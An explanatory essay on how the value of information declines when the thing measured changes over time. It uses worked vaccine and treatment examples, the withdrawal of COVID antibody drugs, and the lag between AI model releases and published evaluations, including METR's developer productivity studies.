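# The value of information when the world changes faster than evidence can be gathered

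## What information is worth, and what changes when the world moves

In decision theory, the value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves when the decision maker gets the information before choosing. Statisticians and economists worked out the standard calculation in the 1950s and 1960s. It can be done before a study is run, and health economists now use it to judge which clinical trials deserve funding. The calculation assumes that the thing under study won't change before the results arrive. That assumption is often false in an epidemic, or for a technology that is replaced every few months.

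### One small decision

Suppose a health ministry faces an outbreak of a new strain and owns a vaccine made for an older one. The vaccine either works against the new strain or does not, and the ministry can launch a campaign or hold back. If it launches and the vaccine works, the campaign averts 100 deaths. If it launches and the vaccine fails, the campaign pulls nurses and money out of other care and costs 60 lives. Holding back scores zero in both cases. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

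The ministry's scientists think the two states are equally likely. These probabilities, held before any new evidence arrives, are the prior. Launching is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average, which is more than zero, so a ministry acting on the prior launches.

An ideal study would reveal whether the vaccine works. Half the time it would show that the vaccine works, and the ministry would launch, for a payoff of 100. The other half, the ministry would hold back, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 50, which is 30 more than launching without the study. That difference is the expected value of perfect information, and no real study of this question can be worth more.

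Real tests make mistakes. If a laboratory test is right 80% of the time, whichever state is true, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) raises the 50% prior to 80% after a positive result and lowers it to 20% after a negative one. After a positive result, launching is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After a negative one, it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so the ministry holds back and gets zero. The two results are equally likely, so the ministry expects 34 if it tests first, 14 more than if it launches without testing. This gain is the expected value of sample information, the same quantity as before but calculated for a real study with a known error rate.

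All of that 14 comes from the negative results, because after a positive one the ministry does what it would have done anyway. A negative result, which happens half the time, lets it avoid an expected loss of 28.

If the test were right only 60% of the time, a negative result would lower the probability that the vaccine works from 50% to 40%. Launching would still be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, so the ministry would launch whatever the result. The test would be worth nothing, even though it changed the ministry's beliefs. In general, information has no value if none of its possible results would change the choice. Here the test has value only above 62.5% accuracy, and each extra percentage point beyond that adds 0.8, up to a maximum of 30. In *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), the economist Jacob Marschak showed that the value of information follows this pattern for any decision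 with two options and two states, with a flat "useless" stretch followed by a straight rising line.

The value of information depends as much on the prior as on the test. If the scientists had been 90% sure that the vaccine works, perfect information would be worth only 6. The 80% test would be worth nothing, because even after a negative result the probability that the vaccine works would be about 69%, and launching is the better choice whenever that probability is above 37.5%.

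### Where the idea comes from, and the free-information result

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer 2000), first published in 1961, turned this reasoning into a working method. Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to apply utility and subjective probability to ordinary sampling problems. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard asked what a construction firm should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid on a contract, and he computed the answer as the difference between two expected profits. Howard also objected to engineers' habit, taken from communication theory, of measuring information by probabilities alone. Marschak quotes his observation that, by this measure, losing your whole fortune and having whale steak for dinner carry the same information if they are equally improbable.

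In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds earlier versions in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

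The vaccine case illustrates the proof. Without the test, the ministry must pick one action to cover both possible results, but with it the ministry can pick an action for each. It can still launch regardless, which earns the same 20 as before, and having more plans to choose from cannot make the best one worse. Let g(k, a) be the payoff of action a in the cases where result k occurs, weighted by their probability. Then Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a). For the ministry, the two sides are 34 + 0 = 34 and 34 − 14 = 20. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes, where a government that can set the best regime for each state of the union raises at least as much total income as one that must impose a single regime on all of them.

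David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this from a choice between some evidence and none to a choice between two sources. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that one signal serves every Bayesian decision maker at least as well as another if and only if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, someone can turn a 90% accurate test into an 80% accurate one by flipping one result in eight at random, so nobody should prefer the 80% test at the same price. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. If one test rarely misses a working vaccine and the other rarely passes a useless one, the better choice depends on the stakes.

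Skyrms lists the conditions on which Good's theorem rests. Gathering evidence must not change the state, and the same actions must be available afterwards. He illustrates how these conditions can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. The decision maker must also be certain that they will update correctly on the result and then choose the best action. The theorem holds in Savage's version of expected utility but fails in Richard Jeffrey's, where a person's own act can count as evidence about the state.

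Ahmed and Salow argue that even in Savage's setting the result is less obvious than it looks. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Looking therefore always makes the wrong parity seem more likely. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if she is right, she does better not to look. The example depends on the contested premise that someone can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence she has received. People reading a trial report or a laboratory printout usually do know, so the clock is a small worry here. A much larger one is that the result covers only free information, and as Ahmed and Salow stress, information is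 free only if getting it takes no time or money and forgoes no other opportunity. Marschak complained in 1969 that statisticians comparing studies did not explicitly consider whether collecting a sample took an hour or a month.

### Four ways a moving world interferes

**The measured quantity drifts.** Suppose the 80% test takes a month, and there is a 10% chance that the virus changes in that time so that a working vaccine stops working or a useless one starts to work. A result that was 80% reliable about last month is then right about today with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and its value falls from 14 to 9.2. Its value falls to 2 if the chance of change is 25%, and to zero at about 29%, even though the test is as accurate as before about the virus it measured. With a 25% chance of change, even a perfect test falls in value from 30 to 10.

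In this example, age degrades a result in the same way as Blackwell's random flips. Marschak proved that this holds whenever the next state depends only on the present one. An old perfect observation is then a noisy copy of a newer one, so no decision maker should prefer it. He also showed that a detailed survey from two years ago can be more useful than a crude one from today. Another exception arises when the world changes in cycles. Someone choosing a restaurant for Sunday, for example, learns more from last Sunday's menu than from Friday's.

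Drift can also make it a mistake to delay a decision to learn more. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, consider a navy that checks one sector a day for a submarine that moves daily, and must name its position on a set date. If the navy initially knows only the long-run odds of the submarine being in each position, an extra day of searching never hurts, though the gains shrink quickly. In one example with four positions, the best chance of a correct guess is 48.9% after one observation and 50.0% after two, and further observations add nothing. If the navy starts with better knowledge than the long-run odds, an extra day can hurt. Shaiderman and Solan construct a case with two positions in which every added day lowers the chance of success, because it brings one more look but also makes the navy's initial knowledge one day older. This doesn't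 contradict Good's theorem, which compares looking with not looking before a decision at a fixed date, whereas postponing a decision to study it also changes the date.

**The loss from waiting grows with the outbreak.** Suppose the vaccine's effect on the strain is fixed but the outbreak is growing, so that a working vaccine would avert 100 deaths if launched today, 90 after one week, 70 after two and 30 after three. This loss is the delay cost, which is what is lost by acting later, apart from anything learned in the meantime. Launching today is still worth 20. Waiting for the 80% test is worth 30 if the result takes one week, 22 if it takes two and 6 if it takes three. Waiting is therefore better than launching today if the result takes one or two weeks, but worse if it takes three, even though the test's accuracy and the virus are unchanged. Marschak called this effect impatience and distinguished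 it from the obsolescence of data. A faster campaign reduces the delay cost, but only fresher data fixes obsolescence.

**Options appear or vanish.** Good's theorem assumes that the same actions are available after the study as before it. If there is more than a 41% chance that the manufacturer will sell its doses elsewhere during testing, the ministry should launch without testing, because it can get the 34 it expects from an informed choice only if the doses are still available. Possible new options are a reason to wait. If a vaccine matched to the new strain might arrive next month, a campaign that uses up the budget today gives up the chance to buy it. Economists call the value of keeping that chance option value. A new option can also leave a sound study without a use, because a trial that settles whether the old vaccine beats nothing no longer settles what to buy.

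**The means of measurement stops working.** A virus can lose the stretch of genes that a test looks for, and a benchmark for software can leak into the data that programmers train the software on. The quantity being measured may not have changed, but the reading no longer tracks it reliably. Suppose the ministry's test has slipped from 80% to 60% accuracy, and the ministry, unaware of this, still holds back after each negative result. Its expected score is then 0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60) = 18, two less than if it had never tested. Drift that the ministry allows for can only reduce the value of a free result towards zero, but a faulty test that it still trusts can make that value negative.

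### How quantities move

A quantity is nonstationary when its value or its probabilities change over time. Four patterns cover most of what a decision maker meets.

| Pattern | From one period to the next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The last value plus a random step, with no pull back | A flu virus's surface proteins moving away from those in last year's vaccine |
| Return to a long-run average | The gap from the average shrinks by a fixed share, plus a random step | Emergency-room visits settling down after a holiday weekend |
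| Sudden switch | No change for a while, then a jump to a new level | A new variant displacing the old one within weeks |
| Exponential growth | The value multiplies by a constant factor | Early cases in an outbreak doubling every week |

An old measurement loses value differently under each kind of change. Under pure drift, the last reading remains the best forecast however old it is, but its likely error grows with the square root of the time elapsed. When a quantity tends to return to an average, the reading loses its use at a steady rate. If half of the gap between the reading and the average closes each week, an eighth is left after three weeks, and the historical average soon forecasts just as well. After a sudden switch, an old finding may be wrong, and the decision maker needs to know whether the switch has happened. Under exponential growth, the level goes out of date almost at once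 (ten weekly doublings multiply it by 1,024), but the growth rate can stay useful for much longer, so it is the better thing to measure.

The pattern therefore affects what is worth studying as well as how soon. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) examines this in bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one picked. In one example, the payoffs are redrawn independently every round, with averages of 0.35 for one option and 0.30 for the other. What is learned in one round doesn't help predict the next, so the best policy always takes the first option. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is currently the best, keeps exploring and earns an average of 0.325 a round.

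Their other example has six options and a single switch halfway through 100 rounds. One option is never the best before the switch, but its payoff reveals which option will be the best afterwards. Methods that look for the option that is best now neglect it. A method that seeks information about future best options samples it early, gives up some reward, and then makes almost no mistakes after the switch. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, had earlier traced Thompson sampling's failures in changing settings to the same problem, that it ignores how fast each piece of information loses its use. Both papers rely on theory and simulation, and Song and colleagues' two examples assume that the decision maker knows the probabilities by which the world changes, which ministries seldom know.

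The first practical step is to estimate how fast the existing evidence is going out of date. That estimate and the expected losses from delay can be used to estimate the value of a study whose answer arrives late, which helps in deciding whether to act now, wait, or act while measuring. If waiting would lose too much, some trials are designed to give early results, but until those arrive there is only prior knowledge to act on. Late and incomplete data need correcting before they describe the present. When the answer keeps changing, someone has to measure again and keep evidence reviews current. When a technology changes faster than a legislature can meet, the rules for it need to allow for that change.

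## Estimating how soon evidence will go out of date

Before commissioning a study, a decision maker can compare how long the study will take to produce results, how long its finding will hold, and how long the decision can wait. Rough estimates are usually enough, because these times often differ severalfold.

The reporting time ends on the day the result reaches whoever must act. It includes approvals, recruitment, follow-up and analysis, and peer review if the decision maker relies on journals. The deadline is the latest day the result can arrive for waiting to be better than acting at once. In the vaccine example, waiting for the laboratory test was better than launching at once if the result took two weeks but not if it took three, and the deadline falls just after two weeks. It is harder to judge how long the finding will hold. One measure is the half-life of evidence, the time after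 which a finding predicts the current state half as strongly as it did when it was new.

The half-life starts on the day researchers collect the data. Suppose a trial recruits patients evenly over four months and reports two months later. Its average observation is four months old when a ministry reads the results. If the half-life is six months, the finding has 63% of its original predictive strength left. If the ministry bases a one-year policy on it, 16% will be left when the policy ends.

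A study that will miss the deadline cannot help with the current decision, though it may help with a later one. The ministry then needs a faster study or has to act on what it already believes. If the study will report in time but its finding will soon be out of date, the ministry does better to study something that changes more slowly, or to plan on measuring again. If the study will report in time and its finding will last, it is worth estimating the study's value in full.

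### How long will a finding hold?

Repeated measurements of a quantity show its persistence, ρ, which is how strongly its value in one period predicts its value in the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of prediction after k periods is ρᵏ, which falls to a half after ln 0.5 / ln ρ periods. This half-life is one week for a weekly persistence of 0.5, 6.6 weeks for 0.9 and 69 weeks for 0.99.

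Measurement error makes a quantity look more changeable than it is. Suppose a ministry surveys mask wearing in the same 50 districts every month, and the districts' figures correlate at 0.72 one month apart and 0.65 two months apart. Using 0.72 as the monthly persistence gives a half-life of about two months. But random survey error lowers both correlations by the same factor, so dividing the second by the first cancels that factor. The persistence is 0.65 / 0.72, or about 0.9, and the half-life is nearly seven months. This correction needs at least three rounds of the survey.

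A quantity that drifts with no pull back to an average has a persistence of 1, so the formula gives no half-life. How long the evidence stays useful then depends on how far the finding is from the point where the decision would change. Suppose a drug is worth buying if it prevents at least 30% of hospital admissions, a trial finds 50%, and the true figure moves up or down by about 5 points a month. The likely error grows with the square root of time, so it reaches the 20-point margin after (20 / 5)² = 16 months. At that point there is about one chance in six that the drug prevents fewer than 30% of admissions. If the trial had found 35%, the risk would have been that high after one month.

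Past measurements give no warning of a sudden switch, so it helps to watch turnover, the rate at which new versions of the thing under study replace old ones. For example, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2021), reported that variants likely to resist bamlanivimab, a laboratory-made antibody against Covid-19, made up about 5% of sequenced viruses in mid-January 2021 and about 20% in mid-March. When one variant displaces another at a steady advantage, its odds (its share divided by the share of everything else) grow by a constant factor. Here they rose from 0.053 to 0.25 in two months, doubling about every 26 days. At that pace, resistant viruses would be in the majority by early May, so anyone with both readings in mid-March could expect the trial evidence for bamlanivimab alone to stop applying to most new patients in seven or eight weeks. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 16 April,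 when the same calculation puts the resistant share at about 37%. The drug had been on the market for five months.

For AI models, the record of releases serves the same purpose. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, estimate that new model families replace old ones every six to nine months. That interval may be shrinking. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, cites an analysis by Trišović of 62 language models, in which each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter period of scientific use. At that rate, the time a model stays in scientific use halves in under three years.

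Recent releases have come faster still. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published pre-release evaluations of three models from the AI company Anthropic within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR's testers had ten business days of access for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) followed three weeks later on the same terms. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) appeared on 9 November but recorded observations from 23 September. That delay was more than twice as long as the testing window for either of the other two models.

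A half-life estimated from past turnover will be too long if turnover speeds up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. A half-life of six months at the old pace would fall to three months at twice the pace, and to between two and five and a half months across that range.

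Estimates based on turnover tend to be pessimistic, because a new version does not necessarily overturn findings about the old one. Gabashvili counts how often a new version came out before a study of the old one did, but does not treat this as proof that the study's result is no longer valid.

Knowing how a treatment works can show where a finding is fragile before anything has changed. Antibody drugs work by attaching to the spike protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells, so a mutation at the attachment site can end the effect. A single antibody should therefore fail sooner than a pair, and an antibody aimed at a part of the protein that rarely changes should last longest. The drugs did fail in that order, but knowing the mechanism did not show when they would fail. In April 2021 the FDA stopped authorizing bamlanivimab on its own but kept two antibody pairs. *Platform for isolation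 and characterization of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, an Australian laboratory study, found that sotrovimab, which targets a highly conserved region, still worked against the Omicron variant when the other antibodies it tested had failed or weakened badly. But according to *Evolution of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Therapeutic Antibodies*, sotrovimab lost far more of its potency against BA.2, a later form of Omicron.

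### What perishes and what lasts

Most studies produce several findings at once, and these can have very different half-lives.

| Finding | How well it usually keeps | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an effect | Poorly | A change in the virus, the tool, the users or the alternative they would otherwise choose |
| Ranking of options | Often well | A change that hits one option harder than the others |
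| Mechanism | Well | Another mechanism that comes to outweigh it |
| Method of measurement | Well, then suddenly badly | A change in what people will agree to, or in what the instrument can detect |

Any change in the setting can alter an effect size, but a ranking of options stays the same when a change affects them all alike. If a new variant makes every drug 20% weaker, the best drug is still the best, and a ministry that only has to choose among them needs no new trial.

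A finding stays true for longer if researchers state the conditions under which it held. The claim that a drug cuts admissions by 70% can suddenly become false, but it is much more likely to stay true if it is limited to patients whose virus the drug neutralises. A laboratory can check whether that condition still applies. For AI models, the equivalent conditions are the model's version and settings and the date of the test. Researchers often leave these out, and a reader who knows neither the version nor the date cannot estimate the finding's half-life. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the testing took place. They estimate that about half of the abstracts drew general conclusions about "AI" that the next release may falsify. Among the medical studies that Bin Tareaf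 and colleagues examined, half of the randomised trials identified the model version, compared with 83% of comparative evaluations.

### Covid-19 antibody drugs

By 2021, two antibody pairs had strong trial evidence. *Strategies Tackling Viral Replication and Inflammatory Pathways as Early Pharmacological Treatment*, a review of early treatments, reports the results of the BLAZE-1 trial of bamlanivimab with etesevimab. Of the 518 high-risk patients given the pair, 11 (2.1%) went to hospital with Covid-19 or died within 29 days, compared with 36 of 517 (7.0%) on placebo. In a trial of casirivimab with imdevimab (REGEN-COV), 7 of 736 treated patients and 24 of 748 on placebo had such outcomes. Each pair cut the risk by about 70%. Later events did not show that these results were wrong for the patients enrolled.

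Omicron, which spread around the world at the end of 2021, carries more than 30 changes in its spike protein. Touret, Baronti and colleagues tested eight antibodies on a sample of the virus and found that six could no longer neutralise it (*In vitro evaluation of therapeutic antibodies*, 2022). Sotrovimab lost the least activity, with a 3.1-fold reduction. A health advisory from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited similar results from an Australian laboratory.

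The FDA acted on this kind of evidence. On 15 December 2021 it stopped authorising bamlanivimab with etesevimab in states where resistant variants exceeded 5% of cases. On 24 January 2022 it withdrew both antibody pairs from use in every state. Cavazzoni (2022), who headed the FDA's drug centre, explained in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* that the CDC estimated that Omicron caused more than 99% of US cases by 15 January, so the drugs were very unlikely to help anyone and could still cause side effects. She left open their return to any region where a susceptible variant circulated, in effect treating the trial results as still valid for susceptible variants.

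An Italian trial shows how long regulators would have had to wait for new clinical evidence. Mazzaferri, Mirandola and colleagues (2022), in *Exploratory data on the clinical efficacy of monoclonal antibodies against SARS-CoV-2 Omicron*, planned to compare the two pairs and sotrovimab, with 420 patients on each. They enrolled the first patient on 9 December 2021 and had 319 in total by 20 January. At that pace, recruitment alone would have taken five and a half months, while the finding's half-life was a matter of weeks and doctors were choosing treatments every day. The investigators stopped enrolling after laboratories reported that two of the three treatments did not work against Omicron.

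Their incomplete data also show a ranking going out of date mid-trial, because the change in the virus affected some drugs more than others. Among the 141 patients with the older Delta variant, none got seriously worse and recovery times did not differ significantly between the drugs. Among the 170 with Omicron, the median recovery was five days faster on sotrovimab than on either pair.

Laboratory tests could stand in for trials here because the mechanism was known and the loss of activity was nearly total. They are much less informative about partial losses. A 3.1-fold fall in activity in a dish doesn't show how many more patients will end up in hospital, and Touret and colleagues called for a rapid check of whether doses needed to change. Even the apparent failures were not certain. None of the Omicron patients who received REGEN-COV in the Italian trial got seriously worse. Mazzaferri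 and colleagues thought the drug might still help prevent serious deterioration, but there were only two such cases in the whole trial, too few for a firm conclusion. The FDA's decision was sound mainly because a mistake would have done little harm to patients who could get one of the four other treatments that Cavazzoni listed as expected to work against Omicron.

### How old published tests of AI models are

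Most research on AI models is published after the models have successors. Gabashvili looked at 1,845 publications that compared language models or tested them against a benchmark or human performance, and measured how old the newest model in each was at publication. The median age more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell modestly in 2026. Among 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release.

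Peer review explains only part of the delay. Among journal articles that appeared after the release of a successor to the model they studied, and whose submission dates Gabashvili could find, 81% were already out of date when the journal received them. Preprints, which researchers post without review, covered models about 109 days younger than those in papers newly submitted to journals.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found the same drift in medicine, where the average gap between a model's release and the study of it grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Literature reviews lagged too, because they pool earlier studies.

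Their explanation is that trialists choose old models. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other designs, but 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a family that was current when a trial began may have been discontinued by the time the trial reported. Long trials would therefore tend to end up in the discontinued group even if every team had started with the newest model. The comparison among current families also rests on only 22 trials. Their advice holds either way. They recommend choosing the newest model when registering the protocol, or designing the trial so that researchers can swap the model without starting again.

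Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap in capability instead of months, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. The typical paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. That is about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models one major version and one tier apart. In the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with a score, the gap was only 3.52 points. The two researchers had to estimate the missing dates, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the typical tested model was clearly behind. Legislators writing AI rules draw on the same literature.

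### METR's two studies of AI coding tools

METR's first trial of AI coding tools was fast by academic standards. It gathered its data between February and June 2025, and the results were in the news by July. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they already knew (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). METR allowed AI tools on about half of the tasks, and most developers used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

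The researchers stressed that they had measured the technology at one moment. Rogelberg's story in Fortune includes that warning. Fortune first ran a version of the story in July 2025 but published it again in January 2026, when METR was already five months into a second study with newer tools.

That second study began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%), where negative numbers mean faster work. At face value, the returning developers' slowdown seems to have become a speedup within a year, although both intervals include zero.

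In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called these data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The study probably underestimated the speedup because it lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI.

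METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they could not say how long a given task had taken.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for the missing speedup in METR's data. It found a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias but cannot show its size, because the data do not include tasks that developers never submitted.

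Better tools made both the finding and the method out of date. Randomly assigning tasks to "AI" or "no AI" works while people are willing to do without AI, and fewer people were willing as the tools improved. Quickly repeating the original trial would not have solved this. Comparing the two studies also doesn't give a clean estimate of how fast the effect changed, since part of the difference between their results comes from who took part and which tasks were included.

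The first study also found that developers in 2025 lost time cleaning up the AI's code, and this finding has lasted better than the study's headline number. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a related bottleneck with much newer tools. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Coding became more productive, but reviewers took longer over the code and sent more of it back, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output.

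The finding that developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points has also stayed useful. METR (2026) drew on it when surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR doubts these levels, with good reason, because its earlier trial found a slowdown in the same months for which respondents now remember a gain. The trial measured time rather than value, so the two results need not match exactly. If people overstate their gains by a similar factor each year, the upward trend is more reliable than any of the three figures.

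Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR tried a design that drops the AI-free group. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

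This was a pilot on a single task, and it measured the advantage of one model over another, so it doesn't show how much either adds to unaided work. It also requires less of participants, who only have to accept an older model for a day. That will work as long as people still think the older model is worth using.

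## Calculating what a study is worth if its answer arrives late

A decision maker who has a rough half-life for a finding can calculate how much a late study would improve the decision. The simplest case has two options and one uncertain number, the difference between their benefits. Suppose the health ministry must fund one of two treatments, and the newer one prevents D more deaths a month than the older one. D is negative when the older treatment is better. D changes as strains come and go but tends to return to a long-run average of 2.

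The ministry has no recent data, so its prior for today's difference is the long-run pattern, a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. A study can measure today's difference with an error whose standard deviation is 5. The half-life is six months. These numbers are also invented.

### From a reading to a monthly value

The ministry first weighs the study against its prior. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the study's result a weight of 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8 and the prior mean the remaining 0.2. If the result is x, the updated estimate is 2 + 0.8 × (x − 2). For example, a result of −8 gives an estimate of −6, so the ministry should buy the older treatment.

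Before the study runs, the ministry can calculate how much the updated estimate is likely to vary. The study's result could vary because the true difference is uncertain and because the study has measurement error, so the result's standard deviation is √(10² + 5²), or 11.18. The updated estimate moves 0.8 as far as the result does, so its standard deviation is 8.94.

The result becomes less informative as it ages. *A Framework for Characterising the Value of Information in Hidden Markov Models* (2021) gives the expected later value of a quantity that returns to an average as the average plus the current gap times a factor that shrinks exponentially. With a half-life of six months, that factor after *a* months is 2^(−a/6). The ministry's estimate for month *a* is therefore 2 + 2^(−a/6) × 0.8 × (x − 2), and its spread is s = 8.94 × 2^(−a/6). It halves every six months, from 8.94 to 4.47, 2.24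 and 1.12.

The last step converts the spread into deaths averted. Without the study, the ministry buys the newer treatment and gets 2 a month on average. With it, the ministry gets the updated estimate when that is positive, and zero, by buying the older treatment, when it is negative. The average of "the estimate or zero, whichever is larger" has a standard formula, the unit normal loss integral, which Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer. Subtracting the 2 that the ministry would get anyway leaves

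V = s × φ(2/s) − 2 × Φ(−2/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. At six months, s is 4.47 and 2/s is 0.447, so V = 4.47 × 0.361 − 2 × 0.327 = 0.96 deaths averted a month.

| Age of the data | Spread of the estimate | Reading that would change the choice | Chance of such a reading | Average monthly gain if it occurs | Value per month |
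|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8.94 | Below −0.5 | 41% | 6.5 | 2.66 |
| 6 months | 4.47 | Below −3 | 33% | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| 12 months | 2.24 | Below −8 | 19% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 18 months | 1.12 | Below −18 | 4% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

### Why the value falls faster than the half-life

The spread halves every six months, but the study's value falls by almost two-thirds in the first six months and by more than nine-tenths between months 12 and 18. The newer treatment starts with a lead of 2, and the study matters only if it overturns that lead. As the result ages, only a more extreme reading can overturn the lead, and the ministry gains less from switching when such a reading occurs. The study's value is the chance of switching multiplied by the gain from switching, so it falls faster than either one.

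If the prior mean were 0, so that no option had a lead, V would be 0.4 × s and would halve every six months, as the spread does. With a lead of 8, the study would be worth 0.91 a month when new and 0.07 six months later. Late evidence is therefore most useful when the options look about equally good.

A more precise study helps little. Even a perfect one would be worth only 3.07 a month when new and 1.15 after six months. A smaller study of fresher data helps much more. If the error falls with the square root of the number of patients, a study with a sixteenth as many patients has an error of 20 and a spread of 4.47 when new, so it is worth as much when new as the full study is after six months.

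Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing, as with the 60% vaccine test. Any study of a reverting quantity eventually provides that little information as it ages. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) replies that their result depends on the form the information takes. If someone picks the form that best suits the decision, even a small amount has some value.

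Suppose a monitoring system reveals only whether the newer treatment is in the worst 5% of its range, where it causes an average of 18.6 more deaths a month than the older one. When this information is new, it is worth 0.93 lives a month, about a third as much as the study. At 18 months it is worth 0.029, against 0.016 for the study, because a warning, though rare, is serious enough to change the choice of treatment even after it has weakened as evidence.

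### Adding up over the life of the decision

The ministry will use the result for more than one month. Suppose the choice of treatment matters for the next 24 months, until a new contract begins, and researchers collect all their data this week. If the result arrives in month L, its total value is the sum of the monthly values from age L to age 24. The study takes staff and money that would otherwise have averted 3 deaths.

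The ministry must also count what happens while it waits. If patients get the newer treatment in the meantime, waiting causes no extra deaths, because the ministry would have bought that treatment without a study. If they stay on the older one, waiting causes 2 extra deaths a month.

| Result arrives | Total value until month 24 | Net gain, newer treatment in use meanwhile | Net gain, older treatment in use meanwhile |
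|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 14.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Month 2 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Month 4 | 6.1 | 3.1 | −4.9 |
| Month 6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −11.2 |
| Month 8 | 2.2 | −0.8 | −16.8 |

The latest useful reporting date is when the study's net gain reaches zero. That is just before the end of month 7 if patients already get the newer treatment, and a little after two and a half months if they have to wait for it. A perfect study at the same cost would extend the first deadline by only about a month.

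Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, set out the same accounting for clinical trials. They add people's benefit from the present mix of treatments while the study runs to their benefit from the best choice after it reports. They then subtract the study's cost and the benefit of making the best choice today and keeping it throughout. If half of the ministry's patients were already on the newer treatment, the delay cost would be 1 a month and the deadline would be about three and a half months. As a quick check, Dymock and colleagues recommend doing the sum for a perfect study first and going no further if even that is not worth its cost.

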